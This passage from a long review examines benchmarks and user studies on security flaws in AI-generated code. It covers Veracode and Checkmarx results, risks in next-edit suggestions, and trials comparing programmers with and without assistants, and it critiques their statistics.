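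*AI Code Security Study 2026*, from AppSec Santa, a small website on application security, gave six models 89 coding prompts that didn't mention security. About one in four of the 534 answers had a confirmed vulnerability. That is well below the 40% from 2021, but the models, prompts and checks all differ, so the comparison can't show how much models improved. The prompts resembled ordinary requests, but they included login forms, file uploads and database queries, where mistakes are more likely to matter than in average code.

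### Veracode's reports

Veracode, a company that sells software for finding weaknesses in code, has published results from the same type of test since 2025. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages. Each task is a single function with a comment describing the desired code in place of the code itself. The prompt doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own analyser scores the answers.

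Eleven recent models passed 56% of the tasks on average, with scores from 50% to 68%. The results for the four weaknesses were far apart. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares them with the figures from Veracode's October update:

| Weakness | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
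| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run a script in other visitors' browsers. Based on the July figures, the pass rate would be about 85% on a test with only the first two weaknesses and 14% on a test with only the last two.

Veracode attributes the gap to the information each task requires. Placeholders are a safer way to write an SQL query wherever the values come from, so a model can learn to use them every time. Avoiding the other two weaknesses requires knowing whether the text came from a user, which a single function often doesn't show. The low scores therefore depend partly on how little code the model is given. In a working project, another function may already clean the text before it arrives. Veracode left out the surrounding code on purpose, because existing database queries would probably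 influence how the model writes the next one, as they did in the Copilot test.

In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average had risen to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared a "record" of 73%, up from a previous high of 68%. However, Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. If the October test used the same 80 tasks, each worth 1.25 percentage points, the new record beats GPT-5 Mini's score by about one task.

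The rise in the average is also hard to interpret, because Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July. Vonk points out that some of the gain may come from the addition of stronger models. Vonk also could not reconcile the 62% average with the breakdowns, since the four weaknesses average 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%.

The July report has a similar gap between its headline figure and its breakdowns. The headline figure of 56% matches the average of the 11 newest models, while the four weaknesses average 49%. The report's charts go back to models from 2023, so the breakdowns probably include older models. If the October breakdowns do too, they understate how much the newest models changed, and those models may have improved somewhat on log injection even though its line is flat.

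Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without checks. This interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but the company chose the weaknesses, wrote the tasks and supplied the software that marks the answers.

### Code that both works and is secure

Neither Veracode nor Pearce and colleagues tested whether the code worked, so a model can pass by leaving out the risky part, for example by never running the required SQL query. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found that this was extremely rare. But the broken password code in the replication of the Copilot test shows that it can affect a whole scenario.

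Joint scoring avoids this by testing the same answer for function and for security. Suppose two models each answer 100 tasks:

| | Works, secure | Works, insecure | Broken, secure | Broken, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | 25 | 15 | 45 | 15 |

B scores higher on security alone, 70 to 45, but A has the higher joint score, 40 to 25. If users throw away broken code, the relevant failure rate is the insecure share of working code, which is 56% for A and 38% for B. A is more useful but also more dangerous, so a single joint score can't replace the full table.

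In July 2026, Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* used joint scoring to rerun two published benchmarks on four models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One benchmark, CyberSecEval, uses short code snippets. The other, SusVibes, places the model in real open-source projects that once contained a vulnerability. Checkmarx, which sells software security testing, initiated and funded the study. It states that an independent research organisation, also called The Weather Report, controlled the choice of tests and the conclusions.

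The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) puts the rate for an earlier generation at 44% to 61%. Lagonsin reports that 24% to 36% of the new models' answers both worked and avoided the weakness that the task targeted, but Checkmarx's page gives that range as a share of the working code only. If a model's code works 90% of the time and its score is 30%, a third of its working code is secure on Lagonsin's reading and 30% on Checkmarx's. On either reading, most of the working code was insecure.

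The study also tested ways to improve the results. A general instruction to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in real projects. A higher reasoning setting didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring a threat model first (a list of ways an attacker might abuse the code) raised the share of working and secure answers to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%.

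Even so, some threat models included the right defence, but the code that followed did not implement it. The two extra steps also made each answer four to five times as expensive. They would be hard to fit into inline completion, where a suggestion has to appear while the programmer is still typing.

On the SusVibes benchmark, low joint scores for correctness and security partly reflect code that doesn't work. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* describes SusVibes as 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. In slides about the benchmark, Songwen Zhao reports that the agent with the most working solutions solved 57% of tasks correctly, but only 11.8% both correctly and securely. In 43% of tasks the solution didn't work, and a programmer who tested it would probably have rejected it. In another 45% it worked but was insecure. These insecure solutions are the danger to software, because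 the usual tests would let them through.

SusVibes results apply only indirectly to inline suggestions. The benchmark tests agents that carry out a whole task, while an inline tool completes a few lines of code that a person has already begun. GitHub also trains separate models for completion, so a test of a flagship chat model may not cover the model that generates inline suggestions.

### Missed weaknesses and false alarms

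Every benchmark that relies on a static analyser is affected by that analyser's errors. Pearce and colleagues left out 7 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's list, mostly because CodeQL couldn't detect them or because finding them requires more than one file of code. One of the seven is missing authorisation. An online shop has this flaw if it doesn't check that the person requesting a customer's orders is that customer.

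Most of their other choices also lowered the count of vulnerable programs. They treated code as vulnerable only if it definitely was, and assumed that functions defined elsewhere were safe. Because they checked each program for only one weakness, a login page without SQL injection counted as safe even if it stored passwords badly. CodeQL also had trouble working out the sizes of memory blocks. It may sometimes have flagged sound code too, which would have raised the count.

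Veracode limits analyser errors by testing only for weaknesses that its analyser detects reliably, so it doesn't use manual review. AppSec Santa ran five analysers and checked every alarm by hand, which removes false alarms but can't find weaknesses that all five missed.

False alarms distort results less in a benchmark than in a sample of ordinary code, because flaws are much more common in the benchmark. For the analyser in the earlier example, only 14% of alarms were correct when 1% of suggestions were flawed, but 91% are correct when 40% are flawed. This is a practical reason to build scenarios likely to produce mistakes, even though they make the main result less representative of everyday use.

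Comparisons between models can still be wrong if the analyser makes more errors on some models' code than on others'. A model that writes its own correct routine for cleaning user input may lose points because the analyser recognises only the standard one. A tool maker may also filter out suggestions using the same analyser that a benchmark uses for scoring. The score will then improve more than the code does, because the flaws that the analyser misses remain.

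### Weighing flaws by severity and likelihood

A percentage of vulnerable suggestions also gives minor and disastrous flaws equal weight. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) propose a score that accounts for severity in *From Model to Breach*. They took 17 of the 2021 Python scenarios that CodeQL can check, corrected errors in four, and tested 15 open-weight models on the set. Between 10.4% and 37.4% of the valid code was vulnerable.

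They then rewrote the scenarios as English instructions, with ten rewordings of each, and had seven models answer every version 25 times. The *Prompt Exposure* of an instruction is

PE = log₂(average of 2^*S* × *P* × *R*),

with a minimum of 0. The average runs over all the wordings. *S* is the severity of the weakness on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale from 0 to 10. *P* is the share of valid answers that are vulnerable. *R* is an estimate of how likely a user is to choose that wording, based on how predictable the text is to a language model.

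If a weakness has a severity of 8 and appears in a quarter of the answers, and *R* is 1, its score is log₂(2⁸ × 0.25) = log₂ 64 = 6. Each halving of the probability lowers the score by one point, so this weakness counts the same as one of severity 6 that appears in every answer. To score a whole model, Vallez and colleagues average 2^PE over the 17 instructions and take the logarithm again, which gives the *Model Exposure*.

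The new score, Model Exposure, changed the ranking of the seven models. CodeLlama 70B had the highest share of vulnerable code, at 32%, but the lowest (best) Model Exposure, at 3.9. Many of its flaws were cross-site scripting, the least severe weakness in the set. Its lead was small, since two other models scored 4.0 and the worst scored 4.9. The formula weights high scores so heavily that one scenario about file paths supplies about half of CodeLlama 70B's total.

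The scores for individual scenarios are more informative. All seven models scored 6.9 or 7.0 on that file-path scenario, but none scored above 1.6 on any of the three SQL injection scenarios. Developers of these models could use these scores to decide where to direct further training, and companies using the models could use them to decide which suggestions to check more closely.

In Prompt Exposure, *R* estimates how natural a wording is, but not how often programmers need the task. The severity figure is an average for publicly reported vulnerabilities of the same type, so a flaw in a bank's login page gets the same figure as one of that type in a student's exercise. The score also doesn't account for whether a user accepts the code.

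### From a benchmark score to users' code

Benchmarks are better at comparing models than at estimating a rate, because giving every model the same tasks reduces the error in a comparison, but small differences still mean little. With 80 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. The error in a comparison is smaller, but the six models that scored 50% to 53% in Veracode's July test are still effectively tied.

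The model with the lower average failure rate can change with the mix of tasks. Suppose model A fails 5% of SQL tasks and 90% of logging tasks, while model B fails 20% and 60%. With equal numbers of each task, A fails 47.5% overall and B fails 40%. If SQL makes up four fifths of the work, A fails 22% and B fails 28%. A team that knows its own mix of tasks should use it to weight the published results for each weakness, rather than rely on the published average.

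Estimating the rate of flaws in users' code from a benchmark score requires several other numbers. For the programmer in the earlier example, 5% of suggestions fall in risky places and 40% of those are flawed, so *p* is 2%. Assuming the tool's filter does not change that share, about 0.7% of accepted suggestions are flawed if the programmer's acceptance ratio is one third. If the ratio is instead 1.4, because the flawed code is shorter or runs more often, the figure is 2.8%, although the benchmark score is still 40%.

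Benchmarks that score suggestions without a user lack a human baseline. *Lost at C* is unusual in comparing programs written by students with a suggestion tool, by students without it, and by the model alone. Completion benchmarks are also of little use for evaluating next edit suggestions, which change existing code. Evaluating those requires tasks with code to replace as well as gaps to fill.

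## Tests of next edit suggestions in working editors

A benchmark can test a code completion with an unfinished file, because the completion depends mostly on the code around the cursor. A next edit suggestion also depends on the programmer's actions over the previous few minutes, so a test has to recreate them. Lyu and colleagues did this to test for security flaws, first with an open model and then by hand in four code editors. They also surveyed developers who use such tools.

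### What the editor sends to the model

The researchers first read the source code of Copilot in VS Code and of Zed, a rival editor. In both, many actions besides typing can trigger a request to the model, including deleting text, undoing a change, moving the cursor and selecting a line. The editor then builds a prompt from recently viewed code, recent edits, the code around the cursor, definitions from other files, an outline of the current file, and any error messages.

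Text that the user typed and then undid stays in the record of recent edits. Suppose the programmer of the online shop pastes the database password into the code to test a connection, then presses undo. The next prompt may still contain the password, even though it is gone from the file. Accepted suggestions also become context, so accepting one unsafe query can lead the model to suggest another.

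Users can't easily see what an editor sends to the model. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *BIG SECURITY RISK! .cursorignore doesn't seem to work*, one user complained that the editor had sent a file of secrets to the model because the file was open, even though it was on the user's ignore list. A reply quoted Cursor's security page, which warned that requests might include ignored files if the user had recently viewed them. The complaint was about chat, and the user did not report a secret appearing in suggested code.

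### Three groups of risk

Lyu and colleagues sorted the risks into three groups. They call the first *context contamination*, in which insecure code or secret data from elsewhere in the project ends up in a suggestion. For example, a programmer looks at a settings file that contains a secret key, moves to another file, and gets a suggestion that includes the key. This doesn't require an attacker, since the key was already in the project.

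*Transactional edits* are series of related changes that the programmer starts and the tool continues. For example, a programmer looking for a bug adds a line that logs an order number. The tool then proposes the same line for the next variable, which holds the customer's password.

The last group, *human–IDE interaction*, concerns where the tool sends the user next and when it stops. (An IDE is a code editor with other development tools built in.) For example, if a programmer fixes one of several unsafe queries, the tool may jump to a distant one and skip those in between.

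### How the tests worked

The researchers used CodeQL to find insecure code in the top 1,000 Java projects on GitHub, and built 410 test cases from the results. In each case they removed the insecure part of a function, which left safe but unfinished code at the cursor. For the contamination tests, they then put insecure code or a secret into one other source of context, such as the edit history.

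The cases cover twelve mechanisms. Eleven have ten cases each, and the twelfth has 300, all of which involve replacing one XML parser, a component that reads structured data, with another. Some parsers will open private files that an attacker's data refers to, unless the programmer changes a setting. The setting differs between parsers, so a suggestion can replace the parser correctly but leave out the protection.

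For the first test, the researchers reconstructed the prompts an editor would send and gave them to Zeta, Zed's open model for next edits. They ran every case ten times, producing 4,100 results. For the second, they took ten cases per mechanism, 120 in total, and replayed them by hand in Cursor, Copilot, Zed and Trae, another AI code editor. They opened the project, viewed the files and made the edits that each case called for, then judged what the tool suggested.

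Zeta failed in 74.44% of the test contexts and the four editors failed in 77.92%. Both figures are averages that weight each mechanism equally. Zeta's failure rate is about 55% if all 4,100 of its runs are weighted equally, because 3,000 of them involve XML parsers, where Zeta failed less often.

| Group | Failure | Zeta | Four editors, average | Range across editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context contamination | Weak cryptography, with no bad example in the context | 90% | 57.5% | 40–90% |
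| | Secret copied from a recently viewed file | 70% | 77.5% | 70–90% |
| | Unsafe query copied from the edit history | 33% | 55% | 0–80% |
| | Password or key restored after the user undid it | 100% | 90% | 70–100% |
| | Unsafe function taken from nearby code | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| | Unsafe file handling taken from test code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transactional edits | Sensitive value written to a log | 82% | 87.5% | 70–100% |
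| | Internal function opened to the web | 90% | 85% | 70–100% |
| | Protective setting lost with a new XML parser | 46.4% | 62.5% | 40–80% |
| Human–IDE interaction | Jump past other copies of a flaw | 90% | 52.5% | 40–70% |
| | Suggestions stop before a fix is complete | 43% | 82.5% | 50–100% |
| | Insecure query after a run of sound edits | 69% | 85% | 80–90% |

### How far the figures can be trusted

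The researchers point out that these are not failure rates in ordinary use, because they built every context to elicit a particular failure. They didn't measure how often such situations arise.

The study also lacked a control with the same file and a clean history, so it is hard to tell how much of a failure rate comes from the contaminated context. Every tool failed every test of unsafe file handling, but in work by Vallez and colleagues, models also did very badly on a file-path scenario without any planted bad example. Zeta's failure rate was 90% for weak cryptography, where the context contained no bad example, and averaged 77% across the five mechanisms with contaminated context.

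The tests with secrets are more convincing because a model cannot guess a random key, so any key that appears in a suggestion came from the context. Zeta restored the deleted password or key in every run, and the four editors did so in 36 of 40. In the edit history test, the code at the cursor used safe queries while the history contained unsafe ones, and Zeta followed the unsafe example only a third of the time. The safe code nearby may have prevented more unsafe suggestions, as it did in early versions of Copilot.

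The researchers scored Zeta's output partly by automatic methods. One program looked for the structure of each flaw, another searched for telltale text, and a panel of five language models judged the cases that depend on meaning. At least four of the five models had to agree, and the researchers settled the 51 split decisions themselves. A suggestion counted as insecure if any of the three methods flagged it. The researchers did not report how accurate the detectors were, and false alarms would distort the lower rates most.

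The figures for single editors are rough because each is based on ten cases. Seven failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate from about 35% to 93%. Each editor failed between 89 and 97 of the 120 cases overall, which is effectively a tie.

Zeta is Zed's own model, so results from the editor can be used to check the reconstructed prompts. The overall rates are almost identical (74.2% in the editor and 74.4% for the model alone), but the rates for individual categories differ. In the editor, the failure rate was 50% instead of 90% for weak cryptography and 100% instead of 43% for fixes that stopped too early. Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher rate of unfinished fixes to the delays that editors add to avoid overwhelming users with suggestions. These delays can cut off a series of edits halfway, which a test of the model alone would miss. Evaluators therefore have to test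 the whole editor to know what users will see.

### What developers reported

Lyu and colleagues recruited for the survey through one global IT company and one American university. They received 385 responses, 241 of them from professional developers. After they removed people who failed an attention check, 269 responses remained, and all percentages are based on these.

Among these respondents, 81.1% had noticed insecure suggestions, and 62.4% had seen the tool suggest test data, such as keys, for code meant for real use. Only 12.3% said they explicitly check security, while 57.2% focus on whether the logic works and 14.9% rely on running tests. If respondents could choose only one of these answers, the 12.3% are those who put security first, and others may also check it some of the time. While 28.6% always review suggestions thoroughly, 32.0% only skim or rarely check them. More than half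 (55.0%) accept code because it looks clean.

Self-reports can show what developers are aware of and how they believe they work, but not a failure rate, because nobody can report a flaw they overlooked, and someone who has noticed one bad suggestion counts the same as someone who sees them daily. The sample is also unusual, with about a third of respondents working mainly in security. Lyu and colleagues conclude that only developers with both security training and long experience reliably detect the risks, but they didn't ask respondents to find a flaw. Junior developers made up 60% of the respondents who had never noticed leaked test data, compared with 36% of the whole sample. These respondents may have missed such leaks or never encountered any.

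The tests in editors did not measure attention either. The 69% in the last row of the table is the share of runs in which the model produced an insecure query after several sound edits. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a test of complacency and write that developers accepted an insecure edit in 69% of cases, but no developers took part. The result shows that a good run doesn't guarantee a good next suggestion, so complacency would be risky. Experiments on automation bias would be needed to test whether people become complacent.

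### Scoring a sequence of edits

Some of these failures don't appear in any single suggestion. Suppose the online shop has five unsafe queries. The programmer repairs the first, then the tool skips to the fourth and fifth and suggests correct repairs, which the programmer accepts. The tool then stops making suggestions. The failure rate per accepted output is zero, but the second and third queries are still unsafe. An evaluator has to check the file after the last edit to find them.

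Whether the tool helps here also depends on what the programmer would have done without it. It leaves a programmer who would have repaired all five by hand worse off, but it helps one who would have stopped after the first, even though the test counts the jump as a failure.

Testing suggestions one at a time can also underestimate the rate of flaws when one flawed edit makes the next more likely to be flawed. Suppose 5% of suggestions are flawed when the previous edit was sound, and 60% when it was flawed. A test that always starts from clean code would give a rate of 5%, or 0.5 flawed edits in ten. But a user who accepts ten suggestions in a row would end up with 0.98 on average. Catching the first flaw therefore also makes later flaws less likely, provided that the flaw is removed from the context used for later suggestions. The results for undone edits suggest that pressing undo may not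 remove it.

Most published tests of next edits score one edit at a time for accuracy. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) checks whether the model's edit matches the developer's exactly, whether any of several proposed edits does, or whether the edit is at least in the right place. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) reports that its model's first choice matched the real edit exactly 48% of the time. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) reports that its model got 81% of edits right, at nearly three times the speed of a conventional model that got 83% right. If the developer's edit was insecure, exact matching counts a copy of it as correct and a safer edit as wrong.

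Tests that replay a whole series of edits are closer to what a security evaluation needs. In *EditFlow*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out plausible orders for the edits in 50 real code changes and replayed them with Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By their measure, 68.81% of the recommendations broke the developer's train of thought because they did not follow naturally from the edits already made. In one replay, Cursor proposed reversing a change the user had just made. They did not study security, but reversing a security fix in this way would restore the flaw.

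Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model when it suggests nothing. GitHub reports that its November 2025 model for next edits showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, while the acceptance rate rose by 26.5% and users hid suggestions less often. Users were therefore interrupted far less and, as at Cursor, accepted nearly as many edits. But none of these measures would reveal that a model had stopped making suggestions halfway through a security fix, which would also lower the number shown. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a benchmark made from recorded editing sessions, with separate sets for edits the model must make, edits that would be nice to have, and edits it must avoid. The remaining steps of a security fix could go in the first set, so that stopping early would count as an error.

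A test designed for spreadsheets could be adapted to measure flaws in finished code. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (Agrawal, Le and colleagues, 2026) recreates 52 spreadsheets as sequences totalling about 12,000 user actions. After each action, the tool makes a prediction. The test software accepts or rejects it, updates the remaining actions, and continues until the spreadsheet is complete. For code, the software could accept flawed and sound suggestions at the rates measured in real users (*f* and *g*), and an evaluator could then count the flaws in the finished program. Running the same sequence with the tool switched off would show how many flaws come from the starting code and the scripted edits alone.

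## Experiments in which programmers use the tools

To find out what programmers do with suggestions, researchers need to run experiments with people. They usually give two groups the same programming task, let only one group use the tool, and compare the finished programs. The two best-known trials, published in 2022 and 2023, reached different conclusions about security. Both used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, so their figures are out of date, but later experiments still build on their methods.

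### The shopping-list trial

For *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues recruited 105 students and randomly assigned each to work with or without a completion tool. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C. The tool imitated Copilot. When a student paused for three quarters of a second, it showed a few lines of grey text, which the student could accept with the space bar. Fifty-eight students handed in code, 29 in each group.

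In C, programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, so a small mistake can let a program overwrite the wrong part of it. One student submitted a function identical to one of the tool's suggestions. It passed the basic tests but had three weaknesses. The most serious was that it copied an item's name into a fixed space without checking its length, even though the maximum length was written near the top of the file. A long name would therefore overwrite whatever came next in memory.

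Students with the tool wrote more code than those without it (281 lines on average, compared with 248), although with so few students the difference could be chance. Their code had fewer severe weaknesses (those on MITRE's top 25 list) per line, but slightly more per function.

The averages per function given earlier, 2.21 and 2.09, don't match the rows of the table they come from. The rows add up to 443 severe weaknesses in 226 functions with the tool and 306 in 169 without it, or 1.96 and 1.81 per function. Part of the difference between the groups comes from which functions each group finished. If each of the 11 functions counts equally, the averages are 1.85 with the tool and 1.82 without.

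### Testing whether a tool is much worse

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data from two groups differ too much to fit the assumption that the groups are the same. A trial with 58 students could easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one would not show that the tool is safe.

Sandoval and colleagues therefore used a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than the alternative's. The test starts from the assumption that the tool does too much harm:

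*μ*₁ > 1.1 × *μ*₀,

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average numbers of severe weaknesses per line with and without the tool. If the observed data would be unlikely under this assumption, the researchers reject it and conclude that the tool raises the rate by less than 10%, if at all.

Another way to run the test is to calculate an upper limit for the ratio *μ*₁/*μ*₀, with 95% confidence, and see whether it is below 1.1. Three invented trials show how this works:

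| Estimated ratio | Upper limit | Conclusion with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.08 | Not much worse |
| 0.95 | 1.30 | Undecided |
| 1.05 | 1.09 | Not much worse, although the tool does some harm |

In the real trial, the p-value was 0.04 for functions that compiled and 0.06 for those that also passed the basic tests. The paper describes both results as significant, but only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The weaker result is for working functions, which people are more likely to use.

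This test supports the claim that, in this setting, the tool probably raised severe weaknesses per line by less than 10%. The paper's conclusion that language models "do not introduce new security risks" is broader than the test can support. Even a 10% increase could matter, since at two severe weaknesses per function it would add one more for every five functions. The comparison also leaves out the 47 students who never handed in code, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of students.

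### The model working alone

The researchers also tested the model in *autopilot* mode, with no person selecting its output. A program requested one function at a time from the model and kept the first version that compiled, stopping after ten failed attempts. This imitates a user who accepts everything that compiles. The researchers generated 30 complete solutions this way but audited only five for security, because checking them by hand took so long. All five came from the model that the students had used.

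With each function weighted equally, the model alone left 1.80 severe weaknesses per function, almost the same as students with the tool (1.85) and without it (1.82). If the students had removed many of the model's flaws without adding their own, their code should have been clearly better than the model's. There is no sign of this, but five solutions are too few to be sure.

The averages are similar, but the results differ widely between functions. In the function that finds the most expensive item, the model alone left 2.8 severe weaknesses and assisted students left 0.63. In the functions that save and load the list, the model left none, but none of its versions passed the basic tests. Autopilot mode can therefore get a good security score because its code doesn't work.

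### Who wrote the bugs

The assisted students' finished code contained 564 security bugs of all severity levels. To find out where each bug came from, Sandoval and colleagues compared the final files with the log of accepted suggestions. They counted a passage as the tool's if it matched a suggestion exactly or still resembled one after editing.

| Origin | Share of lines | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|
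| Written by the student | 60% | 63% |
| Accepted and left unchanged | 16% | 16% |
| Accepted and edited | 18% | 20% |

Lines from the tool were about as likely to contain a bug as lines the students typed, so the students did not choose or fix suggestions well enough to make the accepted code safer than their own.

The comparison with unassisted students is a better guide to the tool's effect on code quality than whether each bug was in an accepted suggestion or typed by the student. A student who accepted a faulty line might have written the same line unaided, or the tool may have copied the bug from code the student had already written. A student may also have typed a bug after seeing something similar in a suggestion.

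### One bug from suggestion to finished file

The researchers followed one bug, called *use after free*, more closely. Each item on the shopping list has a name, and safe code makes its own copy of the name. The faulty code stores only the location in memory where another part of the program keeps the name. If that part later frees the memory, the list points to whatever the program puts there next.

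The finished files contained 53 instances of this bug, the same as the number of faulty suggestions that students accepted (53 of 230, as noted earlier). The equal totals are a coincidence and don't mean that students never repaired the bug. Six students finished with fewer instances than they had accepted, 11 fewer in all, and seven finished with more, 11 more in all. One student accepted ten and had five left at the end. Four students accepted none but had eight instances between them.

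The table also appears to list only students whose finished file contained the bug, since all 24 had at least one instance. Students who rejected every faulty suggestion, or accepted some and repaired them all, are missing. The 23% acceptance rate calculated earlier may therefore be wrong for the assisted group as a whole.

Repeated suggestions also make the acceptance rate harder to interpret. The student who received 69 of the 230 suggestions accepted only five, and without this student the rate rises to 30%. Only two of the functions have to store a name, so the tool must have offered nearly the same line repeatedly. Someone who ignores a faulty line four times and accepts it the fifth time has an acceptance rate of 20%, even though the faulty line ends up in the program.

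In one possible case of exposure harm, the bug's first recorded appearance was in a suggestion that a student rejected. The student later wrote two instances of the bug by hand. The suggestion may have given the student the idea, or the student might have written the code that way anyway.

The acceptance ratio also depends on the count of *sound* suggestions for the same lines, which is missing. If students accepted 60% of those, the ratio would be 0.38, and their choices would have removed many flaws. At 15%, it would be 1.5, and they would have favoured the faulty version.

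### Five short security tasks

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 participants who had an assistant with 14 who did not, on short tasks that clearly involved security. Most participants were students, and 15% were professionals. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. The assistant, a more powerful version of Codex, was in a separate window. Participants typed a request, read the answer and copied it into their program if they wanted it.

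The researchers left out a sixth task because its wording was too vague. The table gives the results for the other five, calculated from the published breakdown. "No verdict" means the answer was missing, didn't run or used code the researchers couldn't judge.

| Task | Secure, with and without assistant | Some security mistake, with and without | No verdict, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21%, 43% | 67%, 43% | 12%, 14% |
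| Sign a message (Python) | 3%, 21% | 61%, 64% | 36%, 14% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12%, 29% | 85%, 57% | 3%, 14% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36%, 50% | 36%, 21% | 27%, 29% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21%, 14% | 64%, 71% | 15%, 14% |

On the first four tasks, fewer people gave a secure answer with the assistant than without it. In the message-signing task, though, mistakes were about equally common in both groups, and the unassisted group had more secure answers because more of its answers could be judged.

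The database task tested for SQL injection, the flaw in the online shop. The paper's text reports it in 36% of assisted answers and 7% of unassisted ones, a significant difference (p = 0.041). But the paper's breakdown, like the table above, shows 21% for the unassisted group, which is three people out of 14 instead of one. With three, the p-value would be about 0.3, so whether the difference is significant depends on how the researchers classified two answers.

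Perry and colleagues also analysed all five tasks in one regression, controlling for programming experience, student status and whether someone had taken a security class. Based on the published coefficient, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.02, p = 0.056). This is suggestive evidence of harm, but it is weaker than the abstract's statement that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code". The regression has no term for the individual participant, although each person contributed several answers. Accounting for this would probably widen the interval.

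### Confidence, copying and editing

After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their answer was. On average, people with the assistant gave higher ratings on every task, even though their answers were more often insecure. On the encryption task, people who gave insecure answers rated them 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but only two people without the assistant gave an answer classed as insecure.

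People who gave secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who gave insecure ones. On the file task, they rated their trust at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. They may have checked more because they trusted the tool less, or they may have known enough about security to both trust it less and check more.

Perry and colleagues also counted how often participants copied the assistant's output, depending on whether they had security experience:

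| Task | Copied, no security experience | Copied, security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Files | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| C | 0% | 0% |

On two tasks, people with security experience copied much less. This shows greater caution but not necessarily better selection, because someone who copies fewer sound and fewer flawed answers may have the same acceptance ratio as someone who copies more of both.

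In the assisted group, 87% of secure answers had required significant edits, which is the study's strongest hint that people's own work matters. The published breakdown implies about 31 secure answers, so about 27 of them were far from anything the assistant had produced. The study measured edits as the distance between the final text and the assistant's closest output, so some participants may have written most of the answer themselves. The figures don't show that editing made answers secure, since insecure answers also ranged from close copies to heavily changed text.

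The assistant's answers seem to have replaced other sources of information. People who solved the file task securely tended to know the right method already or find it on the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants with an assistant searched less. For the signing task, the assistant's answers often used a library described as insecure in its own documentation. One participant added a missing import to one of these answers, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code.

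Perry and colleagues used screen recordings to trace mistakes. In the database task, 30% of assisted participants made an SQL injection mistake in which the assistant played a part, and 6% made one without its involvement. In contrast, *Lost at C* found that students wrote most of the bugs themselves, but it attributed a bug to the assistant only if the code still resembled an accepted suggestion. Perry and colleagues attributed a mistake to the assistant if it was involved at all, even when the participant or a website also contributed.

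### Copilot on two problems in C

*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, by Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024), reports an experiment meant to resolve the disagreement between the two trials. Each of 25 participants, mostly graduate students, solved one problem with Copilot and another without it. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to process a file of transactions. Each solution's security score was the percentage of possible types of weakness it avoided.

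On the sign-in problem, the median score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the harder problem, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling with a hard problem stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay as secure as before. But neither difference was statistically significant. Only solutions that passed a basic test counted, which left 18 for the harder problem. With about nine per group and scores this spread out, the study had a good chance of detecting only a true difference of roughly 24 points or more.

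Participants accepted 84% of the suggestions and later edited about 20% of those they accepted. The researchers couldn't trace individual flaws to the person or the tool, because a weakness often existed only in combination with the rest of the file. The acceptance rate still limits how many flaws participants could have removed by rejecting suggestions. Suppose 40 of every 100 suggestions were flawed, as in the 2021 benchmark. Even if all 16 rejected suggestions were flawed, participants would have accepted the other 24 flawed ones, about 29% of the 84 they accepted. Any large improvement would therefore have to come from editing.

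### Professionals using security libraries

Professional programmers usually build encryption and login systems with libraries, which are safe only with the right settings. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether Copilot helps programmers use these libraries safely. They hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each developer completed one Java task with Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time, and another without it. The researchers told the developers that they would judge the code on both function and security.

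One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone succeeded, but those with Copilot took 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 for those without it. The other task was to let a desktop program read the number of unread messages in a Gmail account, with the user's permission. Of the 22 developers with Copilot, 20 produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it.

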